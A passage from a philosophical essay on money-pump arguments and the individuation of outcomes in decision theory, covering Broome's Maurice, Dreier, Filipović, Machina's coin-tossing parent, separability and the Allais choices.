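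Ngo also concludes that none of the theorems behind expected utility requires utilities to attach to states instead of histories. He considers someone who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. If each city has a fixed value to her and she could have stayed where she was, she has wasted the $150. If she values whole histories, the payments show only that she values the round trip more than the alternatives. Ngo later wrote that he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for histories, were useful. His claim about the theorems does not depend on those definitions, and the example of the traveller with the elderly father is enough to establish it.

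### Tickets for next Monday's shirt

Preferences about dated states or whole histories can still be cyclic, and then a dealer can exploit them. fbacus shows this with the shirts. Suppose the wearer has a ticket for a red shirt next Monday. For that Monday, she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. Before Monday, she trades the red ticket for a yellow one and the yellow ticket for a green one, and then pays a dollar to trade the green ticket for the red one. She will still wear the red shirt on Monday, but she has a dollar less.

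The passenger's defence does not help the wearer, because all three tickets are for the same day. She cannot say that she wanted yellow first and red afterwards, and she never wore the yellow shirt. A wearer who foresees the trades could stop early, as the traveller with cyclic preferences did. But the dealer can then use the upfront version of the pump. He asks for a fee to let her keep the red ticket, offers a green one if she refuses to pay, and offers a yellow one if she refuses the green.

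Steven Byrnes, another commenter on *A confusion about preference orderings*, says that we should think of a circular preference as one about which of several states the world will be in at a particular future time. The tickets fit this description, but a money pump doesn't require preferences about a single future time. A travel agent could sell vouchers for three itineraries next week, HPH, HHH and HHP. If a customer's preferences among them were cyclic, the agent could charge her for a full cycle of trades before the trip began. This works only if the vouchers are for mutually exclusive histories and the trading doesn't change those histories.

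The important requirement is the last one, that the wearer cares only about what colour she wears on which day and how much money she has, and not about the trades themselves. fbacus thinks this is a fairly safe assumption about human beings.

*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critique of Gustafsson's book, raises the same issue from the exploiter's side. Someone who pays repeatedly to go round a circle of cities may want a "trajectory between cities", not a location. To exploit this person, the exploiter must offer things that match what the person actually wants. The tickets and vouchers show that this is possible in principle. The critique adds that the person may still interpret the whole series of trades as worthwhile. This is a good defence if the person really valued the trades, but a poor one if they adopted the interpretation afterwards to feel better about the dollar.

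Suppose that the wearer enjoys trading tickets, and that each swap is worth ten cents to her. Three swaps give her thirty cents' worth of enjoyment for a dollar. The result is not strictly a souring of what she had, because it includes something extra that she likes, but she would still rank it below keeping the red ticket and the dollar. Her enjoyment protects her only if it is worth more to her than the dollar she pays, as it would be if she valued the afternoon's trading at two dollars.

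Even then, fbacus replies, she may be open to exploitation over the entertainment itself. If she had cyclic preferences about, say, having such an afternoon on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, a dealer could sell her tickets in advance and take her round the cycle again. If she also enjoyed exchanging these tickets, the dealer would have to find something further to offer her. With most people he would soon succeed, because they do not care how they came to hold a ticket for an afternoon of exchanging tickets.

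If an agent cared about every exchange at every level, the dealer could never return it to an outcome it had already held. Gustafsson addresses this difficulty by limiting the differences a rational person may care about. This limit matters most for people who care about which options they declined.

### Does this leave the theory with anything to do?

*A confusion about preference orderings*, a LessWrong post by nostalgebraist, starts with states rather than histories and stipulates that the states include everything the agent cares about. An agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A is then as well off as before, even after ten thousand rounds. It loses something only if its money is part of the state, so that it starts in A with $10 and ends in A with $7. Even then, the round trip would do no harm if the agent could recover the $3 by magic. According to nostalgebraist, the trouble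 with a cycle therefore depends on the fact that money does not appear from nowhere, and an agent that knows this about the world can plan around it.

The Upfront Money Pump shows that planning is not always enough. But nostalgebraist is right that returning to the same place is not in itself a loss, and that we have to know what else the agent cares about. Several commenters, including fbacus, replied that an agent happy to go in circles forever simply likes histories of that kind. They said that, strictly speaking, people's preferences are about complete histories of the world, down to the last detail.

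nostalgebraist objected that this would make nonsense of some of the most famous arguments in decision theory, including money pumps and the versions of Dutch books in which the bets come one after another. These arguments are about agents that make several decisions over time on the basis of lasting preferences. If decision theory were really about single choices between complete histories, its practitioners would have dismissed such arguments at once as a misunderstanding of the subject. The theory would also have little to do with real decisions, since nobody ever chooses between complete specifications of the rest of their life. Finally, it would require almost nothing. A person's preferences could look entirely different at every moment, and nobody could fault them, because the theory treats a whole history as a single label with no visible contents.

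In reply, fbacus says that an outcome can be a large set of histories among which the agent is indifferent, rather than a single history. For example, I may prefer $100 to $10 without caring what state the universe was in five billion years ago. "I wear a red shirt next Monday and have $1,000" describes many histories, but someone who cares only about shirts and money can treat them all as one outcome. A series of decisions can then affect which of these sets the actual history belongs to, so money pumps still apply, provided the agent does not care about the trades.

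This answers the complaint about the famous arguments. The shirt wearer makes three decisions over time, based on lasting preferences about sets of histories, and she loses a dollar. The argument can no longer show that someone is irrational from their movements and payments alone. It never should have, because the passenger and the commuter would then have counted as irrational too.

The complaint about real decisions is weaker than it looks. nostalgebraist says that people could only work out preferences between whole lives by aggregating their preferences about particular events. That may well be how people do it, but they can aggregate preferences without simply adding them up. The traveller with the elderly father considers the exhibition, the fares and her father, all familiar to her, and ranks the histories in a way that no sum of daily values can match. Because the histories are coarse-grained,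 she only has to compare four of them.

The last complaint is stronger, and fbacus partly concedes it. Money pumps work only against agents whose preferences have additional structure, in particular indifference to the trades themselves. fbacus answers that realistic agents have this structure, so the restricted result is still important. I find this convincing as a claim about most people and most purchases. But the argument then shows only that cyclic preferences are irrational in an agent that doesn't care about the trades. Gustafsson wants a requirement that applies to every rational agent, and we can't derive one from what people usually care about.

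Ngo is more pessimistic because he is asking a different question, whether we can predict how very capable agents will behave from their coherence. He says he would take it as a sign of inconsistency if you refused an ice cream and accepted the same offer a second later. But the outcomes differ, because the second time you would have an ice cream and also remember refusing one. We ignore such differences because they don't matter to us, but no theorem prevents an agent from treating them as immensely important. To predict anything, we would have to sort outcomes by the features people consider important, while leaving out goals that extend over time, like the book and the song. Ngo would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour.

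He and fbacus can both be right. An observer who has to guess what an agent cares about learns little from being told that its preferences over histories are consistent. But the shirt wearer knows that she cares about the colour and the dollar, so for her the requirement is quite specific.

### Telling a trip from a pump

Someone who has seen only the traveller's receipts could learn more by asking her what she had wanted before she set out. She would have gladly bought both flights together for $400, as people do when they buy return tickets. The shirt wearer would have refused to pay even a dollar for her three swaps if they had been offered as a package at the start. However, someone who would not have chosen the whole sequence in advance has not necessarily been money-pumped. A man who moves to Paris for good, hates it and flies home has only changed his mind, even though he never wanted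 a round trip.

Another useful test is whether she would take the same history for less money. The passenger would gladly fly for $100 each way, so the fare is a cost to her and not something she values, but nobody offered her a free day in Paris. The shirt wearer would also have liked to pay less for her red shirt, and she could have had it for nothing by keeping her ticket. Someone who turns down a cheaper way to get exactly the same thing either does not care about the money or wants to pay, so her payments are no evidence that she has lost anything.

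The remaining question is whether she would rather have stayed where she was and kept the fare. She should answer it using what she knew when she paid, because a passenger who spends her day in Paris sheltering from the rain may wish she had stayed at home even though she did not choose badly. By this test, the traveller who pays a fee to remain in San Francisco also makes a mistake. She pays knowingly and gets what she expected, but she would rather have stayed there and kept the fee, which she could have done by refusing every offer. The commuter may wish that his home, office and weekends were all in one city, but as things are he would still rather pay for the journeys than spend the whole week in Berkeley.

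## Maurice's choice between Rome, the mountains and home

The traveller to Paris had no cycle in her preferences once we distinguished one day from another. Dates do not help Maurice, a character whom the philosopher John Broome introduced in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and discussed again in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). If Maurice can visit Rome or stay at home, he prefers to stay at home, because cities bore him. If he can visit Rome or go mountaineering, he prefers Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. But if he can go mountaineering or stay at home, he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. With H, R and M for home, Rome and mountaineering, his preferences are

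H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

The cycle has the same form as the one among the apple, the banana and the cherry, but Maurice has a sensible reason for each preference. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, since a trip to Rome is a cultured thing to do.

### Two ways of staying at home

Maurice can reply that "home" describes two different outcomes. Let Hᵣ be staying at home after turning down Rome, and Hₘ staying at home after turning down the mountains. He likes the first and would be ashamed of the second, so his preferences are

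Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ.

Maurice's preferences no longer form a cycle if staying home after declining Rome and staying home after declining the mountains count as different outcomes, even though they differ only in what he declined. Counting them separately is an example of fine individuation, sometimes called reindividuation.

Filipović (2024) points out in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that such cases are easy to construct. They need only two considerations that matter to the agent and conflict in some pairs of options but not in others. For example, cowardice matters to Maurice only when he compares home with the mountains.

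In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen gave another example, which Mamou (2018) retells in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. But when offered both apples, the guest politely takes the small one. If we describe the options only by what the guest eats, these preferences are cyclic.

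The finer description is easier to accept here than in Maurice's case, because it includes what the host eats. When the guest takes the big apple, the host gets an orange in one choice and a small apple in the other, whereas Maurice's two ways of staying at home need not differ for anyone except him. Under the finer description, the guest's three choices involve six different divisions of the fruit, so the guest's preferences cannot form a cycle.

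### A label for every menu

If Maurice may distinguish outcomes by what he declined, anyone else may do the same. Call the set of options from which an agent chooses a menu, and suppose the agent picks one option from every menu, however erratically. Now label each option with its menu, so that an apple chosen from {apple, banana} is a different outcome from an apple chosen from {apple, cherry}. No choices can then be intransitive:

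- Each labelled option belongs to only one menu, so the agent's choices compare it only with other options from that menu.
- An intransitive pattern requires a chain X ≻ Y ≻ Z, in which the agent rejects Y in favour of X and chooses Y over Z.
- The agent would therefore have to both reject and choose Y from the same menu, which is impossible.

We can also rank all the labelled options together by giving the value 1 to every option the agent chooses and 0 to every option it rejects. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it fits all the agent's choices. A similar construction can make any policy maximize some utility function.

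Splitting one option in two is enough to remove a cycle of three. The fruit trader can say that he prefers an apple offered with a banana to the banana, the banana to a cherry, and the cherry to an apple offered with a cherry. Broome asks, in a line that Mamou quotes, "Where will it all end?" If options can always be split this way, transitivity excludes no pattern of choices.

Filipović illustrates the problem with an investor called Herb, who wants only the highest return on his money. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are as orderly as Maurice's. But describing the outcomes this way does not explain why Maurice seems reasonable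 and Herb does not.

### When a difference counts

Broome's remedy is to restrict the labels, counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. He also states the restriction as a rational requirement of indifference. On this version, we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires people to be indifferent between two outcomes if no justifier distinguishes them.

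Herb's preferences are irrational on both versions if the other shares on a list give him no reason to want a share more or less. On the first version, the two Fiat outcomes are the same outcome, so his preferences form the original cycle. On the second, the outcomes are different, but Herb must be indifferent between them. He prefers the first Fiat outcome to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to the second Fiat outcome, so transitivity requires him to prefer the first Fiat outcome to the second, which is incompatible with indifference.

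Mamou and Filipović disagree about what the principle implies for Maurice. According to Mamou, it makes his two ways of staying at home identical. Filipović reports that Broome ties justifiers to goodness, so Maurice has a justifier if staying at home after refusing the mountains really is cowardly. Filipović's reading fits the principle better. If cowardice makes an outcome worse, which the principle itself does not settle, Maurice may distinguish the two outcomes and keep his preferences.

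Filipović's main objection is that it is often hard to tell what counts as a justifier. He changes the story so that Maurice will watch a documentary about mountains if he stays at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Filipović argues that to decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a worse outcome, we must already know whether Maurice may rationally distinguish the two outcomes, which is what the principle was supposed to tell us. And if feeling silly counts as a justifier, it is not obvious why Herb's hatred of certain pairings shouldn't, since both are unpleasant feelings that a particular alternative causes.

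This shows that the principle depends on a theory of what is good, but not that it is circular. We can ask whether cowardice is bad, or whether an evening of embarrassment is worse than an evening without it, before we consider anyone's cyclic preferences. The answers will sometimes be controversial and may depend on the setting. Filipović notes that people in different cultures regard different things as cowardly, so of two people with the same preferences and reasons, one might be rational and the other not.

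Gustafsson adopts a similar principle but changes it to allow for preferential gaps. Suppose two outcomes are so different that reason requires us neither to prefer one to the other nor to be indifferent between them. Broome's principle counts them as the same outcome, because no preference between them is rational. Gustafsson instead treats two outcomes as the same exactly when reason requires indifference between them.

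Gustafsson considers the objection that this principle makes sameness intransitive. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. If reason requires her to be indifferent in those last two cases, each pair is a single outcome, yet she may still prefer three lumps to one. He answers that she can distinguish one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps do not.

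Gustafsson does not discuss whether refusing a mountain is cowardly, but his principle should excuse Maurice if it is rational to care about avoiding cowardice. He already counts a fair result and an unfair one as different outcomes because people may rationally care about fairness.

### Why this troubles a Humean

David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. *Can a Humean be moderate?* defines a Humean as someone who agrees that no preference is irrational on its own. Extreme Humeans hold only this, while moderate Humeans also hold that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Moderates accept a means-end constraint, which requires you to prefer one act to another if you prefer its result and don't care about the acts themselves. They also accept consistency constraints, including transitivity. Many people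 who use expected utility theory hold some version of this moderate view, since the theory's axioms restrict how preferences fit together without specifying what to want.

Broome argues that the moderate view is unstable. If reason never requires indifference, people can label each option by the menu it comes from, and transitivity then excludes none of their choices. But requiring indifference means counting a particular preference as irrational whatever else the person prefers, which a Humean cannot accept. In the passage Mamou quotes, Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

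A moderate Humean can sometimes criticize Herb without saying what he should want. A Fiat share pays the same return whether the alternative was Renault or Volkswagen. If Herb wants only return, and doesn't care about the act of choosing one share over another, the rule about means and ends already requires him to be indifferent between the two Fiat outcomes. But the Humean has no similar objection if Herb also cares about the pairings for their own sake, which is the case Broome's argument requires.

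In another version by Filipović, Herb expects Italian cars to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War, but he considers this only when he compares Fiat with Volkswagen. The example is meant to show that the problem remains even if we ban labels that only describe what was next to what. But in this version Herb has a strange belief about share prices, and Hume allowed us to criticize a passion that rests on a false judgement. The example is therefore weaker evidence that a Humean must accept any preference at all.

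### Who chooses the description

Mamou defends the moderate Humean by limiting the scope of decision theory. On this view, we apply the theory to a description of a decision problem, which we assume includes everything the agent cares about. The agent can then use the theory to work out how to be consistent, but not which description is correct. Maurice may describe his problem in either of two ways, but not both. If he says that only the destination matters to him, his preferences are intransitive and irrational. If he says that refusing the mountains matters too, they are transitive.

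Mamou uses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to show how much depends on how outcomes are described. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most subjects prefer a programme that saves 200 to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. But when the same programmes are described by the number of deaths, most prefer the gamble to a programme under which 400 die. The usual verdict that these people are inconsistent assumes that "200 are saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome to them. Someone who cared about the difference between saving people and letting them live could reject that verdict.

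Mamou wants a separate theory to settle which descriptions are acceptable. Filipović replies that if the agent's own concerns determine the description, Herb will insist on two Fiat outcomes and escape. If something else determines it, then transitivity is kept from becoming empty by that separate theory, not by the assumption that the description is complete. Filipović's reply seems right. Mamou concedes that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed at the stage where we choose the description, so the defence moves Broome's problem to another theory without solving it.

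It might seem that we could avoid choosing by averaging. In the version of decision theory due to Richard Jeffrey, agents rank propositions, and the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Maurice assigns 8 to staying at home without cowardice, 6 to Rome, 4 to the mountains and 2 to staying at home as a coward. If he doesn't yet know which trip he will turn down, and thinks the two kinds of staying at home equally likely, the desirability of staying at home is

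½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5.

Home then comes between Rome and the mountains, and his ranking of the three is transitive. But once he knows what the alternative is, home is worth either 8 or 2 to him, and he makes the same three choices as before. We can't tell from the average whether he may distinguish the two cases.

The philosopher Philip Pettit had suggested in 1991 that we look at the properties that move people. Someone may want to see a film but not want to disappoint his mother, who would like his company, so going to the film has one property that attracts him and another that puts him off. On this account, Maurice's two ways of staying at home differ because only one is cowardly. Pettit thought that we have to rely on our everyday understanding of people to know which properties matter, so decision theory cannot stand on its own. Mamou finds this last step unsupported. Everyday understanding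 also leaves Broome's question open, because we may understand that Herb dislikes seeing Fiat next to Volkswagen and still wonder whether it is rational for him to act on that.

### Asking Maurice what matters to him

In *Rational Preference* (1996), James Dreier tries to keep transitivity from becoming empty without telling people what they may want. He relies on preferences that no choice could reveal, which he calls non-practical. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and a version of staying at home in which he has turned down only Rome, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down too. But he can imagine staying at home with no cowardice involved and ask himself whether he would prefer that to mountaineering.

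Maurice's four outcomes form six pairs. His choices can reveal his preferences in only three of them:

Hᵣ ≻ R, R ≻ M and M ≻ Hₘ.

Transitivity then requires three more preferences, all non-practical:

Hᵣ ≻ M, R ≻ Hₘ and Hᵣ ≻ Hₘ.

If Maurice lacks any of these, his preferences are intransitive even with the finer outcomes. For instance, he might prefer mountaineering to staying at home even if nobody, including himself, could think him a coward. Cowardice would then not explain his cycle. Dreier would also ask whether he prefers mountaineering because he cares how it relates to the alternative of staying at home. If Maurice had never noticed that his preferences went in a circle, or had noticed and didn't care, Dreier would call him irrational.

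Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. Nothing suggests that she would prefer a cowardice-free holiday at home to the mountains, so she seems to fail Dreier's test even though her preferences are as reasonable as Maurice's.

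In Mauricette's case, the test applies to the wrong outcome. She cares about the difference between two ways of being in Rome, so we should split Rome into two outcomes and leave home as one. Her ranking, from best to worst, is then Rome without homesickness, the mountains, home, and Rome with homesickness. Transitivity requires her to prefer Rome without homesickness to home, and she may well do so. Mamou anticipates this kind of reply and objects that people would have to examine many impossible comparisons to show that they were rational. That is a burden when there are many options, but asking what the agent cares about, as Dreier does, helps identify the comparisons that matter.

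Filipović's more serious objection is that Herb can have the required non-practical preferences too. He may sincerely prefer Fiat offered with Renault both to Volkswagen and to Fiat offered with Volkswagen. Anyone with cyclic choices could have suitable preferences of this kind, so Dreier's test excludes no pattern of choices. Dreier would reply that whether a preference is rational depends on the person's other preferences. A particular person can still fail the test, such as a fruit trader who cares only about the fruit and admits that an apple is the same to him whatever was offered with it. But Filipović is right that we could never tell that the trader fails by watching what he chose.

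### Selling Maurice his own holiday

Maurice can be money-pumped even though his ranking of the four outcomes is transitive, so a money pump may not show which labels to allow. Suppose he has booked a mountaineering trip. A travel agent charges him a fee to change it to Rome, and another to cancel Rome and let him stay at home. The agent then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third fee and ends up with the trip he had at the start.

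Broome replies that the last offer is sharp practice because it turns Maurice's comfortable holiday at home into a cowardly one, as though the agent "stole his shirt and then sold it back to him". Filipović rejects this reply, arguing that the agent uses no knowledge that Maurice lacks. He concludes that money pumps work only when we describe outcomes as goods that people can exchange, such as a trip to Rome, and cannot justify transitivity for outcomes described more finely.

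But if Maurice knows that the third offer is coming, he will not accept the second. He can predict that if he chooses home, he will end up in the mountains having paid three fees, and he prefers Rome. So he pays one fee and goes to Rome, an outcome he prefers to the one he started with.

The Upfront Money Pump also fails to exploit him. Suppose he is at home, and the agent first asks for a fee to let him stay there. If he refuses, the agent will offer him Rome for free, and if he refuses that, the mountains for free. Maurice knows that he would go to the mountains if he refused Rome, so he would accept Rome. He therefore compares Rome with paying to stay at home. There are two possibilities:

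- If he can pay the fee without being a coward, he pays. But he could have stayed at home for free only by refusing the mountains, which would have been cowardly. He has paid for a holiday that he could not have had for free.
- If paying the fee is itself cowardly, he prefers Rome and goes there for free.

These results assume that Maurice may care about cowardice. If reason required him to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, then in the first case he would have paid for something he could have had for nothing. So we can't use the money pump to work out which differences he may care about, because we have to know that before we can tell whether he has lost anything.

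Filipović prefers to give up the finer labels. Home is then the same outcome whatever Maurice declined, and his preferences are cyclic but rational. Maurice can avoid going in circles by taking the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Outcomes can still include some history, since $100 stolen differs from $100 received as a gift, whatever else was available. The drawback is that transitivity no longer applies to every rational agent. Herb could use the same method to defend his own cycle, and Filipović leaves open exactly when such cycles are acceptable.

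### Maurice, the Paris traveller and the Tuesday trader

Someone who makes the dealer's three fruit swaps at a cent each might say he has lost nothing, because he cares that each swap happened on a Tuesday. The table compares him with Maurice and with the traveller who paid to go to Paris and then to come home.

| Standard | Maurice | Paris traveller | Tuesday trader | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
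| Any label will do | Excused | Excused | Excused | Transitivity excludes no choices |
| Broome: the difference must make a preference rational | Excused if refusing the mountains is cowardly | Excused | Not excused, unless Tuesdays make the swaps better | Requires a theory of what is worth wanting |
| Gustafsson: outcomes are the same when reason requires indifference | Excused if he may care about cowardice | Excused | Not excused, if reason requires indifference to the day | Restricts what people may want |
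| Dreier: the agent must care about the difference and have the other preferences it implies | Excused if he passes | Excused | Excused if he passes | Choices alone cannot show who is irrational |
| Filipović: ignore what the agent declined | Excused, with his cycle | Excused | Probably excused, since the day belongs to the history | Transitivity is no longer universal |

The Paris traveller is the easy case. A day at an exhibition and a day at home differ in ways that anyone may care about, so she can explain her preference between them without mentioning what she declined.

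If the Tuesday trader makes every swap on a Tuesday, the apple, the banana and the cherry all carry the same label, so the label does not remove any cycle among them. He has to defend his trades by saying that he values the swaps themselves, and that an apple after three Tuesday swaps is worth over three cents more to him than an apple he never traded. In that case, his trades may not reveal a preference for one fruit over another.

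Dreier would ask him whether he would make the same swaps on a Wednesday, at the same price. If he would, the day does not explain why he makes them. Dreier would also ask whether he would pay a cent on a Tuesday to swap an apple for another just like it. He should be willing to if he values swapping on Tuesdays for its own sake. Most people who offered the excuse would probably fail these tests, because they would only have thought of Tuesdays after losing the money.

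But suppose he passes them all. If Tuesday is market day and he enjoys the company, Broome can excuse him too, because the company makes the swaps better. If he cares only about the name of the day, Broome would say that reason requires him to be indifferent to it, and Dreier would have no complaint. The trader has lost nothing by his own standards, since he would rather have the three swaps than the three cents. Broome can still call him irrational, but only by criticizing what he wants, and the loss of three cents is no longer evidence of irrationality.

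## A parent who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat

Unlike Maurice, who cared about which trip he had turned down, the mother in this example cares about how a result came about. She has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a fair coin than simply hand it to either of them. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin then argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat.

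Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) uses the mother to defend people whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory. He adapted the example from one the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967, in which an impartial official decides which of two people will receive a good. Diamond was arguing against John Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism, on which tossing a coin is equal in value to simply giving the good to either person. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both people a chance, as Bradley and Stefánsson explain in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*.

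### One toss or many

Suppose a treat given outright is worth 8 to the mother and a treat given after a fair toss is worth 10, but each toss reduces that value by 1. Giving the treat after a single toss is then worth 9 to her, so she prefers it to giving the treat outright.

Suppose first that the only outcomes are "Abigail has it" and "Benjamin has it", along with whatever the mother has spent. Neither outcome mentions the toss, so the extra value must belong to the even chance itself, and her preference violates independence. Let A and B be the two outcomes, and A⁻ and B⁻ the same outcomes after she has paid for a toss. She prefers A to A⁻. She also prefers A to B⁻, because she is indifferent between A and B. Then:

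- Because she prefers A to A⁻, independence requires her to prefer A for certain to an even chance of A⁻ or A.
- Because she prefers A to B⁻, it requires her to prefer an even chance of A⁻ or A to an even chance of A⁻ or B⁻.
- By transitivity, she should prefer A for certain to an even chance of A⁻ or B⁻. But that even chance is the toss, which she prefers to A.

The mother now grants Benjamin's request. Abigail has won, and the mother cannot recover what she paid for the toss. Giving Abigail the treat is worth 8 and paying for another toss is worth 9, so she tosses again and then faces the same choice. After five tosses she has spent 5 and still has the treat, although she could have given both children an even chance for 1.

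Foresight helps only a little. If there is time for at most two tosses, the parent can predict by backward induction that she will make the second whichever child wins the first. If she starts tossing, she will therefore pay 2 for something worth 10, which is no better than giving the treat away at once. Her best plan is to toss once and accept the result, but she knows that she would not keep to it.

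Now suppose that the toss is part of the outcome. "Abigail has it after a fair toss" is worth 10. Once Abigail has won, giving her the treat is worth 10, and tossing again is worth at most 9. The mother pays once and stops. She also satisfies independence, since the expected utility of the toss is

½ × 10 + ½ × 10 − 1 = 9,

and she is comparing it with a different outcome, a treat given outright, which is worth 8. Gustafsson, who counts fair and unfair results as different outcomes, defends her in this way. He argues that she must care about fairness, because otherwise she would have no reason to toss the coin.

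These numbers explain why the parent won't pay for a second toss, but not why she should refuse a free one. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a second toss would make the first unfair. If she tosses again only when Benjamin loses, his overall chance of the treat is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and Abigail's is ¼. This argument assumes that the parent would not also have tossed again if Abigail had lost, since both children would then still have an even chance. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another possible reason that does not depend on this assumption, which is that the treat may belong to Abigail once she has won the toss.

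Including the toss in the outcome makes the mother an expected utility maximizer, but it also weakens the case that everyone should be one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, explains the problem using the same example. The standard axioms apply to lotteries between any outcomes we like, but there can be no lottery between Abigail having the treat without any toss and Benjamin having it without any toss, because a lottery would allocate the treat by chance. The textbook concludes that we cannot expect the mother to have sensible preferences about such a lottery, so we lose a popular argument for expected utility theory.

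### Branches that have closed

Decision-tree separability is the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on branches of the tree that can no longer be reached. Backward induction and nearly all of Gustafsson's money pumps rely on this principle.

Benjamin's argument also relies on separability. If outcomes include only who has the treat, his mother has the same alternatives after the toss as before it, apart from the money she has spent. She can give the treat to either child or toss a coin. Separability then implies that if tossing was the rational choice before, it still is. If outcomes also include the toss, her alternatives have changed, so she can accept separability and still refuse Benjamin another toss.

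The economist Peter Hammond gave the best-known argument for a principle of this kind in the 1980s. He started from a claim about decision trees that he called consequentialism, which is different from the moral theory of that name. As *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) restates it, we must be able to explain the results of an agent's behaviour in any tree as a choice from the possible results. The same must hold for any part of the tree that begins at a later point. So only the available results matter, and an agent partway through a tree should choose as if the rest of the tree were a new problem.

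*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), which criticizes Hammond's argument, divides it into two requirements. At each point, an agent should follow its preferences among the options it still has. It should also end up doing what it would have chosen if it had settled its whole plan at the start. Given some technical assumptions, only agents who maximize expected utility can always meet both requirements. The mother with the coarse outcomes cannot, because at the start she would choose a single toss, but after the toss she prefers another.

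Gustafsson uses only separability, which is weaker than Hammond's principle. He asks why a person making a choice should care about a plan she made earlier or an opportunity she no longer has. Her reasons for the plan may no longer apply, and the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. Anything about the past that does matter to her already belongs in the final outcomes. So if two choices offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, they don't differ in anything she cares about. This makes separability hard to reject, but only because the description of the outcomes includes everything about the past that matters.

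Machina objects that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. He calls Hammond's consequentialism "essentially a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject", in a passage that *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes. Independence prevents what would happen on one branch from affecting how we compare options on another, and separability does the same after one of the branches has closed. Someone who thinks that the branches of a gamble bear on one another before the coin lands need not agree that they stop doing so afterwards. For Machina, a risk that someone has already borne may still matter. Benjamin's chance of winning is gone, but the fact that he had it may be why his mother should now give the treat to Abigail.

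Machina's objection shows that an appeal to separability will not persuade someone who already rejects independence for this reason. It does not show that separability is false. The example of the mother doesn't show this either, because both sides can agree that she should toss the coin once and stop. Gustafsson reaches that conclusion by including Benjamin's lost chance in the outcome, while Machina lets the lost chance affect her choice directly.

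Bradley and Stefánsson test this disagreement with a case involving a third person. An official can give a good to Robbie, or toss a coin between Bobbie and someone else, which leaves the winner slightly worse off than Robbie would have been. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. Suppose Bobbie wins. The official could still give the good to Robbie, and she would do so to avoid the loss if she cared only about how much each person received. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the toss gave two people a chance, which has value, and that ignoring the result would take this benefit away. She can foresee that she will keep to the result for this reason, so her plan is consistent. They allow that she violates separability if outcomes include only amounts of the good, but satisfies it, at least formally, if outcomes also include the chances people had.

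### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais presented two pairs of gambles that test whether people satisfy independence. A lottery has a hundred tickets, and one wins.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Near-certain prize | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| 11% chance | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
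| 10% chance | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer the sure million to the near-certain prize, but prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. No utilities for the sums of money fit both preferences. Let nothing be worth 0, $1 million be worth *m* and $5 million be worth *v*. The first preference requires

*m* > 0.89*m* + 0.10*v*, so 0.11*m* > 0.10*v*.

The second requires 0.10*v* > 0.11*m*, which is the opposite.

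In each pair, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever gamble the person takes. The other eleven tickets offer either $1 million for certain or a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Independence therefore requires the person to take the safer gamble in both pairs or the riskier one in both.

Gustafsson has a money pump for people who make the Allais choices, and it works even if they know every offer in advance. Suppose a dealer is about to toss a coin that will give the chooser the 11% chance if it lands heads and the near-certain prize if it lands tails. He offers to leave this arrangement alone for a small fee. If she refuses, he will toss the coin and then charge twice the fee to swap what she gets for the 10% chance after heads, or for the sure million after tails. She would accept either swap, because each gives her the gamble she prefers.

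But with or without the swaps, before the toss she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. She can foresee that refusing the fee means paying twice as much for the same odds, so she pays the fee. She could have kept the arrangement for free by refusing the fee and then both swaps. To predict that she would accept the swaps, we have to assume separability.

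### Disappointment and money

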